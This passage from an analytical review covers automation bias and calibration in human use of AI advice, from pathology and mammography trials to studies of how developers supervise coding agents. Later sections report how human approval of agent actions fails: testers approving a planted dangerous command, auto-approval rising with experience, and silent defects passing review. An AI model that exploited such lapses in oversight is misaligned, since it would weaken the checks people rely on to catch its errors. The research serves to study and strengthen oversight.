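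Several Sonnet models became better at distinguishing their successes from their failures when the researchers asked them to review their finished work. An LLM's estimates are therefore somewhat useful for ranking tasks. If an LLM estimates a 95% chance of success on one task and 70% on another, the second probably deserves more checking. But a user who requires a 90% chance of success before deployment shouldn't assume the 95% is accurate. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the trend within the Claude family suggests that later models could be better calibrated.

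These results are consistent with the finding that models' probabilities indicated fairly well which answers were right, because Steyvers and colleagues took those probabilities from inside the model. Asking a chatbot "How sure are you?" instead produces a number written as text, and Steyvers and colleagues report that such numbers have been less accurate.

### How far an answer moves an expert

The answer also gives the user a starting value, as the wheel of fortune did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The weight of advice is (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the first estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate.

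For example, suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI system says 40%, and she changes her estimate to 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20), or 0.5. One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable, so moving halfway towards the AI's estimate changes her judgement of the sample from unsuitable to suitable. If the true figure is 18%, the test may miss a mutation.

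Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied this task with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

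The average weight of advice was 0.51, with 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. A separate analysis that predicted the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Experts with more experience moved less towards the AI's estimate.

The AI may have had less influence than these figures suggest. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that ignores whether an estimate moves towards the advice or away from it. If the pathologist had moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, the standard formula would give −0.5, but theirs gives 0.25, as if she had partly followed the advice. Experts also tend to give somewhat different estimates when they look at the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to measure this variation. Time pressure may make estimates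 more erratic, which could raise the measured weight even if the AI's influence stayed the same.

It is also unclear whether a weight of 0.5 is too high. If two estimates are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is s²/(s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's errors and a is that of the adviser's. This weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, 0.8 when the adviser's errors are half as large as the person's, and 0.2 when they are twice as large. An average weight of 0.5 could therefore be sensible overall but too low for the images that the AI judged well and too high for the others.

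The experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though they moved less. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring. But a person who sensibly averages two estimates will also move towards the worse one when she can't tell which is worse.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results were less favourable for deciding whether a sample had at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 judgements that experts made with the AI, they switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of all judgements, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. Some of them may be ordinary changes of mind, but the results show that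 advice can improve estimates on average without improving the decisions that depend on them.

Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it, but this comparison rests on very few cases.

### Summaries that come before the evidence

A chatbot or search engine often shows its answer above the sources, so users see the conclusion before the evidence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether this order matters. They showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how much they liked each one and whether they would buy it for a friend. Half of the participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews, then four of the reviews. The other half read the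 reviews before the summary. Both groups gave ratings after each step.

The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted each other. The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but by only about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had much the same effect in either position, and when they contradicted the summary, people moved further towards the reviews.

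Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchored on whichever source they saw first and that only the reviews could undo this, but an unbiased person might respond in the same way. The summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, whereas the reviews add details to the summary. Wang and colleagues compared how much opinions changed after each source, but final opinions would be a better test of anchoring, as with the insect pictures.

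Even so, placement may matter a lot in practice, because many people won't read further. Everyone in the experiment saw the reviews, so they had a chance to correct the impression left by a misleading summary. A clinician who reads only an AI summary of a patient's notes doesn't get that chance.

Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. This could partly be a result of the scale, because if people already liked a product after reading its description, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. If the scale doesn't explain the whole difference, people may give more weight to warnings than to endorsements, which might reassure those who worry about overconfidence.

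Participants also seemed to underestimate the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. But a source can be influential without being the most helpful, so participants may not have misjudged its influence. The choices were also hypothetical, and we don't know whether people would notice a summary's influence better in a serious decision.

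### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Advice can change how sure people are as well as what they believe. The pathology experts rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5 when working alone and 3.6 with the AI's help. This increase was reasonable on average, because their errors also got smaller. It would be more worrying if wrong advice also made them more confident.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants could answer a question or say "I don't know", and some of them saw an AI's answer. In a replication, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with it. Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, yet people became more confident. Incentives helped only partly.

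The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much harm the AI would do on ordinary questions, where it might well have made people more accurate. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more informative, because it shows that a wrong answer from the AI can replace an admission of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether two drugs interact will probably look it up, but she may see no reason to if a chatbot has told her they are safe together.

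Incentives can only make people try harder. A participant who knows nothing about a subject and can't look anything up has no way to tell that a plausible answer is wrong, however much she would earn by spotting it. The partial effect of incentives could therefore reflect a lack of knowledge or a habit of following AI answers that is hard to break.

### Whether following a good adviser is a bias

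Suppose an AI gets 90% of a large set of questions right, and a person working alone gets 60%. If she can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, she should accept every answer, which will make her right 90% of the time. If an experimenter tests her only on questions the AI gets wrong, she will score zero. Her confidence will also look much too high, although 90% is how confident she should be without further information.

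This policy is sensible only if mistakes do little harm. An AI that is right 90% of the time is worth following only if α is below 9, so at α = 99 she should always say "I don't know". A habit that is reasonable in a quiz can therefore be reckless in a hospital. To show that people rely on AI too much in high-stakes work, researchers need to find out whether people become more cautious as α rises, and whether they become cautious enough.

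A better experiment would mix right and wrong answers in a realistic proportion and tell participants that proportion. Researchers could then compare participants' results with those of simple rules, such as always following the AI. They could also randomly give some participants a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question, which would show how well people distinguish the two when the questions are equally hard.

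Researchers could isolate anchoring by telling one group that the AI's number is random, like the one from the wheel of fortune. Another group could answer twice without seeing any number, to measure how much people change their answers anyway. The pathology study lacked this comparison.

Researchers could also let participants pay to check an answer. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, a mistake costs a dollar and a reliable check costs two cents. Acting without checking loses five cents on average, so participants who want to keep the most money should check every answer. Those who skip a check are relying on the AI too much, even when its answer turns out to be right.

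## Trials with professionals and realistic tasks

Professionals might be harder to mislead than the participants in most experiments because they know more about the work and have more to lose from a mistake. Researchers have tested this by giving physicians, radiologists and nurses advice that is sometimes wrong. Most of these trials measure what professionals do with the advice, and few measure how reliable they think it is.

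### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

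Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% of the time in the other group.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Wrong advice may account for only part of that difference, because the first group had good advice on those cases. A physician in the second group who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked that help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown whether bad advice is worse than none.

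In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial also lacked a group of untrained physicians. The 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped them a lot.

We also don't know how accurate the physicians believed ChatGPT was, because the trial's main outcomes were their reasoning and diagnoses. With about 12 minutes for each case, a physician who thought ChatGPT was right 70% of the time might still have followed it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So some of what looks like overconfidence in AI may just be how physicians treat advice when they are unsure.

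### Experience in reading mammograms

Years of practice might protect people better than a short course. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting what a breast image shows. With each mammogram, they saw a category that was presented as an AI system's suggestion but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable at first, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

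The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the group sizes and experience. The last column is calculated for the 40 later mammograms and assumes that the figures for right advice apply to the 28 with correct suggestions.

| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Correct overall |
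|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the others, but when they received it, they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. As in the physician trial, nobody worked without AI, so we can't tell how many of these cases the radiologists would have got right on their own.

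Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse, because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If they couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong, following the AI more often would have improved their results. But this isn't necessarily a good policy for a real clinic, where a junior radiologist who is unsure can ask a colleague.

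Dratsch and colleagues did ask radiologists to rate the AI's accuracy and their own skill. The inexperienced radiologists gave median ratings of 9 out of 10 for the AI and 2 out of 10 for themselves. The AI had been right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%. This suggests that they overestimated the AI but doesn't prove it, because a 9 on a rating scale doesn't mean 90%. The ten correct suggestions at the beginning may have encouraged the high rating, but the researchers didn't vary the order to test this.

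Two smaller studies also suggest that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable only 23% of the time, compared with 63% for the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time both with and without AI. Each of these percentages comes from just 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents on written breast-imaging cases and found much lower odds of automation bias among those further along in their training (odds ratio 0.09).

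Experience probably helps most when people can check the AI's advice against evidence they know how to read. If the AI wrongly marks an aneurysm, an expert can look at that spot and see that it is a harmless variation, but she has no marked spot to check if the AI marks nothing.

### Cancers the AI missed

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied this kind of error with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases in the final analysis (47%), with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

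On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Aviation researchers would call the additional misses omission errors. But on the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it.

This second result seems odd, since a false alarm ought to make a healthy breast look more suspicious. But the tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers. In one normal mammogram, it marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something suspicious in this mammogram without AI, and only two did so with it.

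Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to call women back in the second round for some reason unrelated to the AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds can't rule this out. The eye-tracking results are some evidence against it, because Sánchez reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. On the missed cancers, they fixated slightly less often and for slightly less time. The changes were small (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47), so less looking probably doesn't explain the whole drop in sensitivity. The readers may have seen the same things and judged them less suspicious because the AI hadn't marked them.

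For the same reason, a clinician who asks a chatbot to list a patient's possible drug interactions should worry about what the list leaves out. She can look up a false interaction that appears on the list, but nothing there would prompt her to check for a real one that is missing.

### Nurses whose judgement reversed

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe a much larger study they ran (Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* names them as the researchers). In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or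 with both. Good performance meant more concern for patients who had an emergency and less for those who didn't.

When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at separating emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse. For example, if a nurse's concern without AI is 4 points higher for emergencies than for other patients, a fall of 100% means that she rates both groups the same, and a fall of 120% means that she is 0.8 points less concerned about the emergencies than about the other patients.

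The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy. The nurses could in principle have overruled it on those cases, but they didn't reliably recognise when its predictions were wrong. Misleading predictions led them to misjudge patients they would have judged correctly alone. Adding annotations made no significant difference. Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how the nurses interpreted the patient's condition, not that the nurses were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. This resembles anchoring on a number more than a decision to trust the system.

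At the middle of each range, a very misleading prediction did roughly 1.8 times as much damage (108%) as a very accurate one did good (60%). If every prediction were one or the other, the AI would improve performance on average as long as fewer than 36% were misleading. If damage mattered 19 times as much as an improvement of the same size, the limit would be about 3%. An organisation that knows only the average effect can't tell whether its AI is within that limit. Morey and colleagues therefore argue for testing people and AI together and reporting the results separately for cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly, a method they call Joint Activity Testing.

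They also write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. This seems to conflict with the mammography results, but the tasks are different. Their own experiment included only a dozen licensed nurses, too few to reveal much about expertise.

### Good advice that physicians didn't use

Professionals can also fail to benefit from AI advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Sánchez reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

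The physicians would apparently have done much better if they had handed in GPT-4's answers. This looks like underconfidence in the AI. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would mean they anchored on their own diagnosis rather than the AI's. But they may also have written poor prompts and never seen the answers that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues proposed both explanations but tested neither.

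The physicians in the Pakistani trial didn't need to prompt well because the researchers offered them ready-made recommendations. They also had training and different cases, but the contrast still suggests that physicians can look too sceptical or too trusting depending on how the advice arrives. A physician who has to type in a question probably starts with her own diagnosis, while one who gets a finished recommendation may start with the AI's.

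### A little knowledge of AI

Some people in charge of high-stakes systems will know a lot about their own field but very little about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowledge of AI affects reliance on it in a military task. The 9,000 participants were members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

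Horowitz and Kahn expected a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. They scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among those who know least, automation bias among those who know a little more, and more balanced use among those who know most.

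The fall among the most knowledgeable people may be smaller than it looks. The published coefficients suggest that 16% is the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The data still support a rise and fall, but not the conclusion that the most knowledgeable people changed their answers less than the least knowledgeable.

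These switching rates also make it hard to tell who relied on the AI too much, because they combine switches from wrong to right with switches from right to wrong. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss and would have agreed with a participant's first answer about half the time. An overall switching rate of 23% is therefore roughly 46% of the cases in which the AI disagreed.

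Participants didn't know that the advice was random, and they weren't good at the task themselves, getting an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right. Taking random advice does no harm to a person who is guessing, so it is debatable whether 25% is worse than 16%. Better evidence comes from people with little confidence in their own ability. When they started with a wrong answer and the algorithm suggested a correction, their accuracy was about 50% among those with little background in AI and nearly 70% among those with more.

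Telling participants that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training", rather than that it was still being tested and trained, increased switching by only 1.7 percentage points. People with a low opinion of AI in general barely distinguished between the two descriptions, unlike those with a higher opinion. A warning that a military system is still experimental may therefore have less effect than intended, although professionals who have used the system would have more information about it than a single sentence provides.

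Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. That may be true of eyesight and quick judgement, but it is less convincing for reliance on AI, because military operators train on a particular system and may hear about its failures.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Professionals in most of these trials may not have known whether they were right, but they should have a better idea of how long their own work takes. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, tested this in a 2025 trial with software developers. According to AI Frontiers, developers with access to AI tools took 19% longer to complete their tasks but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

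A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it and felt like about 80. The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, even though they had just done the work. They may have found the effect hard to judge because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an AI to write code could also feel shorter than writing it, because waiting takes less effort.

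This trial measured developers' beliefs directly, which makes it more useful here than many of the medical trials. But those beliefs were about how much time the AI saves, and someone can be wrong about that while correctly judging how often its code works. The slowdown is also out of date as a guide to current tools, because the developers used systems from before July 2025. Coding models have improved greatly since then, though developers who now save time may still misjudge how much.

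The main lesson for high-stakes work is that asking professionals whether a tool helps is a poor way to evaluate it. If clinicians say a chatbot saves them an hour a day, their hospital should measure the time saved before using it to justify some extra risk.

### Accountability and real patients

None of these trials compared participants who were held accountable for their decisions with participants who were not. It isn't clear whether accountability would make people follow the AI more or less. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a correct one. If she worries more about the second, accountability could make her follow the AI more often.

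The effect of serious consequences is hard to study. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, small payments for accuracy only partly reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, but a quiz payment is a weak substitute for the risk of a patient dying. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. Their own experiment used a military scenario, but it had no real stakes and no civilian version for comparison.

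The researchers also made their systems fail far more often than a hospital would normally accept.

| Study | Share of cases with wrong advice | Comparison without AI | Measure of belief about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician trial in Pakistan | 50% | No | None among the main outcomes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of the last 40 cases | No | Rating of the AI's accuracy |
| Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | 47% | Yes | None reported |
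| Horowitz and Kahn | 50% | Yes (first answers) | Attitudes to AI in general |

Frequent errors in the trials exaggerate the average harm. If wrong advice lowers physicians' performance on a case by 28 points, as estimated above, the average loss is 14 points when half the advice is wrong but only 1.4 when 5% is. However, frequent errors may also make people suspicious. Physicians who catch one mistake might look for others, whereas those who use a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases may have stopped looking. So each wrong answer could do more harm in practice than in the trials, even though the average harm is lower.

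Evidence from real care gives some reassurance about average results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with over 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that cancers between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76 for standard reading. So if the AI's misses led radiologists to overlook some cancers, the additional cancers they found outnumbered those. We can't tell from the trial how often a radiologist overlooked a cancer because the AI had missed it.

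Doctors may become less vigilant even with real patients. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% in the three months after. They may have come to depend on the detector, but because this was a before-and-after comparison, a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

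*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLMs in medicine have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas in a consultation the physician is still gathering information when the AI makes suggestions. A wrong suggestion could then affect which questions she asks, and so what evidence she later has for catching the mistake. But the patient may also say something that reveals it.

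The missing trial would be hard to run. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, researchers would need to follow about 10,000 consultations to observe 100 wrong recommendations, and would then have to work out which ones were wrong. They could observe that many errors much faster by planting them, but doing that in real patients' care would be unethical.

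## Usage records, surveys and interviews

Companies that run AI agents can observe how closely people check the agents' work in real use, without deliberately introducing errors into anyone's care. Their usage records show what people did but not what they believed, and seldom show whether the agent had made a mistake. Surveys and interviews cover beliefs, but researchers have to rely on people's own accounts of how they behave. Most of this evidence comes from software developers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

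### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions by default. They could instead use full auto-approval, which let it act without their approval, and they could interrupt it while it worked. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

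Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A developer who has learned where the agent tends to fail may well supervise it better this way than by reading every routine request. A better agent should also need fewer interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

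The same figures could also mean that vigilance is eroding, because people stop checking when nothing seems to go wrong. The rise in interruptions does not rule this out, since it could come entirely from the switch to auto-approval. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, but users who auto-approve have to interrupt to stop it. As an extreme case, suppose people interrupt only in auto-approved sessions, and all sessions have the same number of turns. New users would then interrupt 25% of their auto-approved turns (5/20) and experienced users about 22% (9/40), even though experienced users' overall interruption rate is nearly twice as high.

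Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. If they interrupt for the same reasons, they inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. They aren't necessarily interrupting too rarely, since most turns are short and may be fine.

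The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the analysis on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on auto-approval from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time made newcomers more likely to approve each step. It also warns that software is unusually easy to test. The clinician can't test a chatbot's answer about two drugs by running it, so she may not learn to supervise well even if developers do.

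### What would separate the two explanations

To tell better supervision from fading vigilance, researchers need to know when the agent went wrong and whether the user stopped it. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake, and two developers have the same interruption rate, 90 turns each. One stops 70 of the mistakes and the other stops 9, which is as many as someone interrupting at random would be expected to stop. If experience improves supervision, the share of mistakes a person catches should hold steady or rise as they stop approving each step. That share should fall if their vigilance is fading, and mistakes should go unnoticed for longer.

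A company could estimate this share by tracing bugs back to the sessions that produced them, or by having experts review a random sample of uninterrupted turns. It would need to follow the same people over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty with the same model. It could also randomly ask some experienced users to go back to approving each action, to see how many extra mistakes they catch. Privacy makes some of this difficult. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could not read the conversations and relied on Claude's classifications.

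Researchers can avoid the problem of finding mistakes by planting one.

### Approval prompts and a planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans doesn't settle this, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. Many users have also chosen not to review every request. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have bypassed them at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a command.

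The stronger evidence comes from a test with 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, since only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

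The decline over the session explains only a small part of the failure. Five in six testers approved the command even when it came early, before they had seen many prompts. If everyone had done as well as that early group, about 179 testers would have stopped the command instead of 143.

One possible reason is that testers had little to lose. They worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects, and may have assumed, correctly, that the researchers would prevent any harm. Some may not have understood the command. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that human approval works badly, because it was arguing for a product change that would make Claude Code ask for approval less often. The figures could still be right, but an independent repeat with developers working on their own code would be much more convincing.

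Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't state whether the timing of the command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already dealt with 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest.

### Fatigue, habit or confidence

Testers might have become less careful because they were tired, because clicking "approve" had become a habit, or because, after 50 harmless requests, they believed the next would be harmless too. Only the last could be overconfidence in the system, since a tired person may fail to read the prompt while still thinking the agent is as risky as ever.

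Anthropic's test can't separate these explanations, but other experiments could. A break should restore a tired person's attention without changing what they believe about the agent. Moving the approval button or changing how the prompt looks should disrupt a habit. To measure confidence, researchers could ask people several times during the session how likely the next request is to be harmful, and compare their answers with how often they catch harmful requests.

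A developer would be justified in becoming somewhat more confident after 50 harmless requests, but by the rule of three, they only rule out a rate of dangerous requests above about 6%. She may have other evidence, though, that the rate is closer to 1 in 1,000. If she needs five seconds to read a request properly, she will then spend about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous one. Reading every request is worthwhile if she would recognise the danger and approving the request would lose her more than 83 minutes of work. She might sensibly skip the reading on a hobby project that she backs up every day, but not on a system that holds a company's customer records.

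### Missed defects and high confidence

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) also planted mistakes, but they measured confidence as well. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the tests supplied with the task, and in two it passed those tests but contained a defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

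Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. These ratings combine participants' confidence in the agent with confidence in their own checking, so we can't tell which was too high.

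In 65 of the 71 tasks, people checked the work beyond running the compulsory tests. In 23 tasks these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those people failed to realise what it meant. Nearly all of these sessions would look well supervised in a usage record that counts activity.

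People who rated their Python skills higher fixed more defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that using agents teaches people to choose better what to check, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A change in suspicion explains this pattern better than fatigue does, because people don't become rested by seeing a failure and tired again after a single success. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between and the tasks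 differed greatly in difficulty.

After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the last three, up from 28%. Their average reported confidence on these tasks barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). Practice may explain some of the improvement in checking.

### What people say about their checking

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Good results led some of them to check less. One said they examined the system's work at first, then handed tasks over once it was clearly "doing a good job".

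In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits among software practitioners. They interviewed 18 people who used AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests and oversight.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Paying close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| Limited or declining attention to permissions | 25.2% |
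| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Becoming less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Paying less attention after several reliable runs | 31.8% |
| Paying more attention when work is important or risky | 70.1% |

Most of these people describe sensible supervision. Besides watching important work more closely, 76.6% said they are more careful with requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend, and it supports Anthropic's more favourable interpretation of its usage records.

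People can only respond to the stakes they perceive, and other pressures can outweigh those stakes. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading anything. A deadline doesn't make an agent more reliable, and urgent work is often important. People who check less after several reliable runs may also be doing so too early. Someone who needs 95% reliability should see 59 clean runs first, unless they have other evidence.

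People's accounts also differ from usage records on complex work. Several interviewees told Salerno and colleagues that they review complex tasks more carefully. Anthropic examined individual agent actions by its business customers and other developers, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, and people may review the finished work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Still, people may intend to supervise complex work more closely but end up involved in less of it.

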